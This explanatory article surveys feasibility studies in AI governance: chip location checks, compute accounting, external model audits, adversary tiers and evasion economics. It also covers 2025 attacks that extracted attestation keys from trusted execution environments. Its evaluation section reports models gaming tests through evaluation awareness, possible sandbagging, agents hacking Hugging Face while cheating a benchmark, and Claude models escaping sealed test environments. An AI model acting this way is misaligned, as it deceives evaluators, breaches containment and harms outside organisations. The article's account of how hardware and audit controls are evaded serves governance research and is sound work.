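# Technical Feasibility Studies in AI Governance Research

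## What feasibility studies ask and what they assess

A technical feasibility study in AI governance assesses whether people could build, deploy and rely on a proposed way of monitoring or controlling artificial intelligence. The proposals include software that reports an AI chip's location, meters that measure the computation used to develop a new model, and inspections under an international treaty. Many have not been implemented, and some of the companies and states they would constrain have good reasons to evade them. A feasibility study tries to establish whether a proposal would work before a law or treaty depends on it.

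The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but its officials cannot reliably learn where a chip goes after it is sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in April 2024 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes software that makes a chip exchange timed messages with servers in known places. The delay can be used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from each server. The paper's main finding, typical of feasibility studies, is that this "seems both feasible and relatively cheap" in the near future, at a likely cost of under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

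A reader cannot tell from that sentence alone whom the software would stop, when it would be ready or who would run it. The body of the paper gives partial answers. IAPS expects the software to deter companies that fear discovery, but acknowledges that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around it. The paper gives no date for "near future". Its open questions at the end include whether chip makers or a government agency would do the checking.

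The research organization RAND (2024) gave a more precise verdict in its study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. It judged that protecting a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers was not then feasible, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. Later researchers can check this verdict because RAND specified the type of attacker, the model's interaction with the internet and the timeframe.

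### The parts of a study

A feasibility study usually has six parts, though their names vary: a requirement, a mechanism, an adversary, evidence, an estimate of time and cost, and a verdict.

The requirement is what someone has to know or prevent, and how reliably. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted inspectors to detect "with high probability" whether a developer had broken a rule on training AI models, at limited cost and without exposing the developer's trade secrets. The mechanism is the tool that would meet the requirement. The adversary is whoever might try to defeat the mechanism, with stated resources and access. Changing the adversary can reverse the verdict for the same technology. For example, GPS can place a chip to within a few metres if its owner cooperates, but researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes a GPS signal.

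The usefulness of a feasibility study's conclusion depends on its evidence and its estimates of time and cost. The evidence ranges from products on sale, through laboratory results and prototypes, to expert opinion. The estimates should cover both designing a mechanism and deploying it across the world's stock of chips.

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, applied the same pattern to controls inside the chip. The report sketches a security module, a protected circuit that would stop a chip from working unless its software and license were up to date. The table compares the three studies.

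| | IAPS | CNAS | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Show that a chip is not in a restricted country | Enforce export controls on the chip itself | Prevent theft of the most advanced models |
| Mechanism | Timed messages between chips and known servers | Security module with a renewable license | Security measures inside AI companies, in five levels |
| Adversary | Three classes, from firms that fear discovery to states indifferent to it | The same three classes | A range of attackers, up to the most capable states |
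| Evidence | Published research and measured network delays | Security features already on commercial chips | Chiefly interviews with 32 experts |
| Time and cost | "Near future"; under $1 million | 18 months to 4 years of work by leading firms | About a year for most urgent steps, perhaps five for the hardest |
| Verdict | Feasible and cheap, though capable adversaries could evade it | Remaining gaps closable with moderate effort | Not yet feasible for internet-connected models against the strongest attackers |

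An entry in one row often depends on an entry in another. CNAS found most of the necessary functions on existing chips, but manufacturers do not typically design these functions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. Hardening them is the main technical challenge behind the estimate of 18 months to four years. CNAS argues that if inspectors could visit occasionally, it might be enough for chips to show evidence of tampering rather than resist it. Inspections could therefore remove part of the engineering problem, and a study that leaves them out will misjudge how much engineering is needed.

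### Technical background

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of machine learning. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example in this literature. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centers, which are buildings with the power, cooling and fast internal networks that the chips need to work together on one task.

Training produces a model. Over weeks or months, chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimate of less than half a cent for producing a thousand tokens (fragments of words) by inference.

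Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP/s, operations per second. Legal thresholds have used both measures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on large clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach the European threshold in 10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, though real clusters run below their theoretical peak and take longer.

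Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip's hardware. A manufacturer can often update it on chips already sold, but changing the circuits requires a new generation of chips. Studies therefore separate "pure-software" mechanisms from the rest.

Several proposals use two cryptographic tools, hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. In practice, any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A developer can therefore record which weights a chip held without revealing them. A cryptographic signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In attestation, a chip uses such a secret key to sign a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and a remote party checks the signature. According to CNAS, Google already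 verifies chips in its own data centers remotely. The method fails if the secret key leaks, and in governance the chip's owner may be the one trying to extract it.

Some chips, including the H100, also contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs there. However, Ansari lists a series of vulnerabilities in SGX, an Intel TEE.

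Export controls are government rules that ban selling certain goods abroad or require a license to do so. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chips sold in the meantime stayed in use. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the rules did not restrict until October 2023, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

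### Five objects of study

Most feasibility studies deal with one of five problems, two of which concern chips. Studies of chip location, like the IAPS paper, assess how precisely a regulator could locate a chip after its sale, and how far an owner could falsify its location. Studies of compute accounting examine whether anyone besides the developer can measure the FLOP that went into a model. Ansari found that the European, American and British arrangements all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

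Weight security and model evaluation concern the model. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. A study of weight security therefore assesses which attackers a company can keep from the weights while its staff and customers still use the model. Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behavior. Its feasibility depends as much on the testers' access, staff and authority as on the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release by agreement with developers, so its work shows little about how an outside body would test a model if the developer refused.

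Treaty verification draws on all of these, because states would have to check each other's compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three parts: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that a party has hidden. A study that reports success on one part may provide no useful evidence about the others.

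### Who writes the studies

Feasibility studies are written by people at think tanks, universities, advocacy groups and, less often, government bodies. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Ansari works in a university engineering school. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes rule-checking hardware that manufacturers could add to AI chips. Two of its four authors came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

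Feasibility studies often combine engineering with policy advice. After describing its security module, the CNAS report advises the White House to set up a working group under the US standards agency, promise access to export markets to firms that build the features, and create a public prize for finding security flaws in existing chips. The engineering depends on policy because CNAS expects much of the development to happen inside chip companies, which need a reason to do it.

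Ansari complains that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write almost all of the governance literature on hardware and rarely ask whether anyone can build what they propose. The complaint applies more to the treaty proposals than to the feasibility studies. Petrie, whose circuit designs Ansari discusses at length, has worked as a firmware engineer at Intel, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

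Other authors deliberately keep the two sides separate. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, excluding legal and commercial obstacles and objections about sovereignty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from an Oxford group, describes how to gather evidence about what a cluster computes, but does not address which computations a regulator should allow. These limits make the engineering easier to judge. They also make "feasible" a narrower claim than it is in a policy report, and readers of both can easily miss the difference.

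### The literature from 2023 to 2026

Earlier writers had argued that governments could use computing power to govern AI. In 2023, Shavit analyzed the "technical and logistical feasibility" of doing so, proposing a scheme in which inspectors would compare records kept on chips with a developer's account of its training runs. Shavit listed open problems and claimed that solving them would be enough to make the scheme work, but did not claim to have a "shovel-ready" solution.

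The 2024 studies were mostly narrower and gave numerical answers. CNAS published its report on chip controls in January, IAPS its location paper in April, RAND its study of weights by June, and Petrie and colleagues their study in August. In December, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) again addressed how hard it is to target export controls well. Coverage was uneven. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI chip registration as "widely discussed, but little researched", particularly on feasibility.

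Later studies compared several mechanisms or proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assesses the technical feasibility of a range of mechanisms one by one. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms and concluded that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked at what point each kind of enforcement would stop working. Their answer depends on scale, because satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, an assessment that was correct when written will become wrong.

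*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds time to a formal model of two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats in secret can reach the frozen frontier faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast, but the mechanism applies to any verification system whose inspectors need a fixed time to notice a breach.

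Feasibility studies have also expanded beyond training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research itself, and its authors acknowledge that work on verification could guide people trying to evade those limits.

Newer surveys do not always contain newer evidence. Ansari rates each mechanism from published work, and the rating for chip location relies heavily on the IAPS paper. Ansari quotes that paper's conclusion but omits the word "seems". Another kind of evidence had already appeared in December 2025, when a Reuters story, carried on Slashdot as *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, cited a source who said that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from message delays and had demonstrated it privately. This supports the IAPS view that the software is feasible. Nvidia would run the servers, but customers would choose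 whether to install the tool, and smugglers presumably would not.

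## Separating technical, organizational and political feasibility in model evaluation

In model evaluation, as with Nvidia's location software, whether a mechanism works is a separate question from whether anyone will adopt it. One example is the claim that independent evaluators can check frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models no more than a year behind the state of the art.

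In model evaluation, technical feasibility means that tests can measure what must be known to apply a rule, which researchers can judge from how well the tests perform. Organizational feasibility means that bodies with the staff, access, authority and money to run the tests exist or could exist in time. Pilots, contracts and staff numbers are evidence of this. Political feasibility means that the developers and governments whose consent is necessary would give it, which researchers can judge from laws, signed commitments and conduct in negotiations.

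Showing that a model evaluation is technically, organizationally or politically feasible does not show that it is feasible in the other two senses. A developer may have a good test but not let outsiders run it. It may also welcome outside evaluators who have no test for the capability that worries a regulator. A legislature can require audits that nobody is qualified to perform.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams assessed deception, offensive hacking and help with laboratory planning, among other things. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes agree to outside testing and that some teams can do it, but it does not establish that the results were accurate enough to justify a regulator blocking a release.

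### Whether the tests measure what a rule needs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR stated that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then, the strongest model it had measured, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

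Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. An evaluator using METR's tasks could not tell a model at 20 hours from one at 60. Telling them apart would require longer tasks, and more staff or a cooperative developer would not help.

Even where suitable tasks exist, a model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a good result overstates how safely it will behave in use. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, has studied this problem with OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), this work showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave, and that models can increasingly favor their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement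 learning (training by reward) progresses.

Test results are therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model writes working attack code during a test, it can write attack code. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may not have found how to elicit it, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outside auditors who conduct a short audit should report only that they "found no evidence" of an ability within the time and access they had. That finding would not satisfy a rule that requires proof of safety.

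In 2026, models under test also reached real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments meant to be sealed, and had then entered outside organizations' systems. Testing for hacking ability therefore requires an environment that can contain the model, which two leading developers had failed to provide.

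The Hugging Face attack also calls into question whether testing "before release" is early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work inside AI companies at the time. But the timing of the attack supports the conclusion, since the agents were internal and a check at release would have come after the damage.

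The choice of what to test can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find a company's main product well controlled but miss a riskier internal version. A company can also change a model's tools or filters after the audit, so the result no longer describes what customers use. A feasibility study should therefore specify which versions and settings the evaluators would test, and at what stage of development.

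### Whether anyone can run the evaluations

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. Their audits cover a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. The costs in the table are their estimates, given "with very high uncertainty", and the dates for the top two levels depend on large investments beginning soon.

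| Level | Duration | Access | What it could still miss | Cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
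| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Each higher level requires less trust in the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they draw on direct evidence but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even if a well-resourced company or state exploits every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think that agreements between the United States and China may need AAL-4.

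The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", but the obstacles need different remedies. AAL-3 requires records that would reveal a secret training run, and producing them is an engineering problem. It also requires several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. Funding cryptography research would not help meet these other requirements.

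A study that rates only the technology can call physical inspection deployable even if nobody has been hired or authorized to carry it out. Ansari rates inspection of data centers as "currently deployable", partly because earlier researchers found no technological hurdle, but notes in the same entry that AAL-4, which includes short-notice inspections, is not yet feasible. Both can be true because inspectors need no new technology to enter a building, but somebody has to employ them and give them the right to enter.

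Pilots provide the best evidence on staff and access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR reported that, with exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of models automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review. These pilots show that a small outside team can do useful work in weeks with a developer's help. They were not designed to test what a team could find if the developer were hiding something.

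Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Their access goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, under which auditors could examine any system they chose.

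OpenAI's program, announced in November, is divided into narrower assignments for four groups. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and similar behavior. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will conduct two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

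These numbers are small, and the same few organizations keep appearing. At six people per company, the four developers in METR's early pilot would need 24 evaluators on site at once. For comparison, The Decoder reported that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply more people, but Brundage and colleagues expect them to need specialist partners for the AI work.

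Requiring auditors to be independent makes the shortage worse, because many people with the right skills own shares in the companies they would audit. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist with few possible clients may be unable to stay below that limit. Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which is paying for the evaluation work.

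Regulators do not yet have an accreditation program they can use to identify competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one, with separate certificates for specialties such as biosecurity. They also recommend a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. Because they doubt the pool of auditors would otherwise grow fast enough, they suggest training academic researchers for the role.

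Evaluation also requires secure facilities. Evaluators need to see sensitive material without creating a new way to steal it, and they need to keep their test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train a model on them. An auditor can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, which protects the company's material but not the questions. Running the evaluator's test on the developer's model inside a trusted execution environment could in principle protect both.

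Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips, using software from OpenMined, a privacy technology group. Brundage and colleagues note that the tests so far have involved only small systems that were not in production use. A frontier model is too large for one chip, and Ansari, relying on a 2024 source, reports that the isolated environments on AI chips did not yet work across several chips. The pilot is therefore evidence that mutual protection can work on a small system, but it gives little reason to expect that an evaluator could use it on a frontier model today.

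### Whether developers and governments will accept them

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories promised to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

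A company could keep the promise in the accord with one modest engagement, but Altman's pledge of employee-like access requires letting outsiders see much of what staff see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the November program, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the accord but concludes that it has not met Altman's pledge.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could see OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

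Publication was another point of dispute. According to the Reuters story carried by NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Under its eventual terms with METR, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need approval to publish. Readers cannot tell which of these arrangements applies if they are told only that a company "works with independent evaluators".

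The consent of a company's leaders may also count for little if its employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed one man's account of the effect on colleagues and said it remained committed to outside assessors.

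Every commitment also depends on an assumption about how many auditors are available. The September pledges depend on a few expert groups being able to spare staff for months, which has proved true for small teams at two companies. The accord depends only on each company finding some auditor or evaluator, and the company can choose whoever is available. Neither provides a supply of auditors for the rest of the industry.

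The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). The evaluators still have to pay their own staff. CNBC quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who sees money as the main problem: "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

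A law requiring an annual audit of every frontier developer would assume the most. By the time it took effect, there would have to be enough qualified auditors for all the developers at once, including developers that had never cooperated with an auditor, and a way to identify who was qualified. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. Passing such a law would be strong evidence of political feasibility in that jurisdiction but no evidence that enough auditors would exist, although a fixed date and a guaranteed market might persuade more people to become auditors.

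### Remote disabling of chips

The same split applies to hardware. If chips needed a renewable license, as in the CNAS proposal, the issuing authority could remotely disable a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its license.

Ansari rates this mechanism's technical and political feasibility separately. The technical rating is "requires R&D", meaning that the mechanism is plausible but lacks a working prototype. The political rating is "speculative", because whoever controls the licenses could switch off other countries' computers, and Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. A single combined rating would have hidden this difference and might have led a funder to expect that a successful prototype would remove the main objection.

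The political rating has weaker support than the technical one. Ansari's scale comes from technology readiness levels, where "speculative" describes a concept with no clear way to build it. The scale cannot measure consent, and the entry cites no government that has considered and rejected such a system. Ansari also gives no organizational rating, although an organization would have to continuously issue licenses for a very large number of chips and decide what to do when a legitimate owner's renewal failed.

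### Whether the three can be separated

One objection to separating the three kinds of feasibility is that the way compliance is verified affects whether states agree to it. A state may reject inspections that would expose its secrets but accept a method that reveals only whether it has kept the rules. If so, political feasibility depends partly on engineering, and a study that rates it separately will be too pessimistic about mechanisms that do not exist yet.

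The negotiations over embedded evaluators partly support this. According to a person familiar with the talks, a key sticking point was that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A secure environment that let evaluators use such information but not take it with them would remove one reason for companies to refuse. Likewise, Ansari notes proposals to share the power to disable chips among several independent jurisdictions, which might make that power more acceptable.

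But Anthropic admitted METR's staff without any such technical advance, after the summer's incidents had drawn public attention to the risks. The arrangement relied on office space, company hardware and negotiated redactions, so consent changed even though the technology stayed much the same. Better verification can also reduce consent, because a party that intends to cheat is more likely to be caught. And evidence from companies, which answer to customers and domestic politics, may not apply to rival states.

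Technical, organizational and political feasibility influence one another, but each needs its own evidence. A study should therefore rate a specific design and rate it again when the design changes. For example, if five governments had to approve before anyone could disable a chip, states might object less. Engineers would then have to decide who holds the keys and what happens when one government does not answer, which Ansari lists among the unsolved problems of shared control over training runs. The five governments would also need a body to run the system, and nobody has yet designed one in detail.

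## Choosing the adversary

Suppose that every AI chip stops working unless its owner renews a license each month. A company could have its engineers look for a way around the check, but it would risk fines and the loss of its chip supplier to save a modest license fee. A state with the same chips could send some of them to a semiconductor laboratory, spend years on the problem and ignore foreign courts. The same licensing scheme might therefore be feasible against the company but not against the state.

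In both cases the adversary has the chip in its own building. Ordinary computer security mostly protects owners from outsiders, but here the owner is the potential attacker. The workshop report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore treats tamper resistance as essential against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors". The word "potentially" leaves open whether a design must withstand states, which can determine whether it is feasible.

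### What the assumption must specify

An adversary's physical access matters as much as its resources (money, equipment and skilled staff). An attacker who can only send commands over a network has to find a fault in the software, while one who can open the machine can also attack the circuits. Time also helps the attacker, because someone who owns a chip for five years can use any weakness that other people publish in the fourth year.

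The number of chips an adversary must defeat depends on what it wants. Reading one secret may require defeating only one chip, but a frontier developer might train on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, an example given in the workshop report. Whether penalties will influence an adversary depends on how much it minds being caught. An adversary with an accomplice in the supply chain may not need to attack finished chips, because the accomplice can build in a weakness before the chips leave the factory.

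The adversary's role can matter too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing the use of finished models and finds that the technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial use. That readiness holds only if the organization running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. The paper rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

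### Three tiers of adversary

In the earlier study of hardware, Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers and proposes a different standard of defense for each.

| Adversary | Attacks to expect | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actors avoiding license costs or reporting | Mostly on software, such as altered firmware or disguised workloads | Signed firmware and checks at startup, which chips like the H100 already have in some form |
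| Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment on general sale | Hardened circuits or enclosures that make evasion cost more than compliance |
| States | Work in specialist laboratories, and weaknesses inserted during manufacture | Traces of tampering that inspectors can find, and registries that reveal inconsistencies |

Some designs already have difficulty withstanding a second-tier adversary. One published license check uses about 40,000 transistors for each of its many security blocks. Ansari thinks this number looks too low once engineers add the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need against physical attack.

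RAND's report on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are governance functions built into or attached to chips, starts from what chips can do today. Ansari quotes its finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features for cloud data centers, where customers who do not trust one another share machines. RAND called for more research into keeping HEMs secure when an adversary possesses them. Its separate study of model theft grades attackers up to the most capable states, but in that study the defender owns the hardware.

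In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by contrast, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device meant to withstand tampering by states. The device, called a flexHEG, puts a checking processor and the AI chip in one protected enclosure. They hope to use it where deterrence fails, against terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment or powerful states that can resist it.

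Their verdict is looser than this requirement. They are confident that "some variant" of the proposal is technically feasible, but add that early versions may have to compromise on security. A variant that stops companies but not states would satisfy the verdict without meeting the requirement. They do not specify which variant they mean, which anyone citing the verdict in support of a treaty would need to know.

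### When evasion pays

For the first two tiers, a mechanism does not have to be unbreakable if breaking it is a bad bargain. Evasion does not pay when

C + (p × F) > G

where C is the cost of circumventing the mechanism, p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and G is what the adversary gains by evading the rule.

The result depends heavily on whether the attacker must repeat the work on each chip. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They assume that evasion is worth $10,000 per chip over three years.

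| | Attack repeated on every chip | Attack that, once found, defeats all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Further cost per chip | $12,000 | $100 |
| Total cost for 1 chip | $62,000 | $5,000,100 |
| Gain from 1 chip | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost for 10,000 chips | $120.05 million | $6 million |
| Gain from 10,000 chips | $100 million | $100 million |

Neither attack is worth making on one chip, even if nobody is looking for it. On 10,000 chips, the repeated attack still loses money, but the other, which breaks even at about 505 chips, makes a profit of $94 million. Deterring that attack at 10,000 chips requires an expected penalty, p × F, of more than $94 million. The penalty itself must therefore exceed $188 million if inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the evasion, or $940 million if they have a 10% chance.

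A blog post by struct (2024) proposes a corresponding design rule: the cost of defeating HEMs should grow at least in proportion to their number. A single software flaw in every chip breaks this rule. A design that forces the attacker to extract a different secret key from each chip comes much closer to satisfying it. Proportional cost is not enough by itself. If the repeated attack in the table cost $8,000 per chip instead of $12,000, the attacker would make a profit of about $20 million on 10,000 chips.

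Regular firmware updates can reduce the attacker's gain. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should stop working unless their owners install new firmware regularly, for example every three months. If an update closed the flaw after three months, the gain from 10,000 chips would fall from $100 million to about $8.3 million, and the profit to about $2.3 million. At a 50% chance of detection, a penalty of $5 million would then be enough. Updates help only if firmware can repair the flaw and the attacker cannot use the flaw to block them.

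The condition is less informative about states. A government may value a secret training run for military reasons that no fine could outweigh, and other governments may be unable to fine it. For a group indifferent to punishment, the penalty is irrelevant and only its ability to afford the attack matters.

### The 2025 attacks on commercial chips

In 2025, academic researchers tested the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that several governance proposals rely on and showed that C can be much lower than experts had assumed.

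Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers with a device costing less than 50 euros. The attack worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, two widely used TEE technologies. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers had broken AMD's protections the year before with $10 of equipment.

A few weeks later, a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, which extended such attacks to newer servers. *TEE.fail* puts the cost of the attack at under $1,000, using secondhand equipment within a hobbyist's reach (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. With the gain of $10,000 per chip assumed above, an attacker would need more than 17 chips to profit at the old price but only one at the new price, leaving aside labor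 and the risk of discovery.

The attack defeated SGX and TDX on recent Intel Xeon server processors, and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 generation. The researchers extracted the secret attestation keys from Intel machines that still reported a fully trusted, up-to-date status. They could then sign false statements for other machines. They also ran work without protection on Nvidia chips while passing Nvidia's own check. They did this by compromising the processor that works alongside the AI chip and did not take a key from the AI chip itself.

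These results weaken two parts of Ansari's scheme. Ansari expects commercial actors to attack mostly software, but a company that owns its servers can easily afford $1,000 and a few weeks of a technician's time. Ansari also argues that physical attacks do not scale, because even a state could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one by one. That remains true of attacks that change how each chip behaves, but an attacker who steals an attestation key by physically attacking one machine can use it to produce false statements for many. This attack therefore belongs in the right column of the table, although it appears to belong in the left.

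The manufacturers did not dispute that the attack works. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. Intel had advised anyone relying on such a machine to understand how well it is physically protected.

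Schneier (2025) rejected this defense in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues describe a gap between design and use that explains much of the disagreement. Manufacturers built server TEEs for data centers whose operators keep intruders out, but many customers, especially in blockchain projects, use them because they do not want to trust the operator. AI governance also needs protection against the operator, whom a regulator may suspect.

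The remedies have the same problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both attacks to a processor feature that only new hardware can correct, and notes that machines in closely guarded data centers are harder to attack. After the disclosure, several blockchain projects began accepting only machines in known secure locations. A regulator could do the same, but guards employed by the chips' owner would give no assurance against the owner. Other designs still exclude such attacks, including *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), which aims to keep AI models secret on devices outside data centers and lists TEE.fail and Battering RAM as out of scope.

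### Preventing tampering or leaving evidence of it

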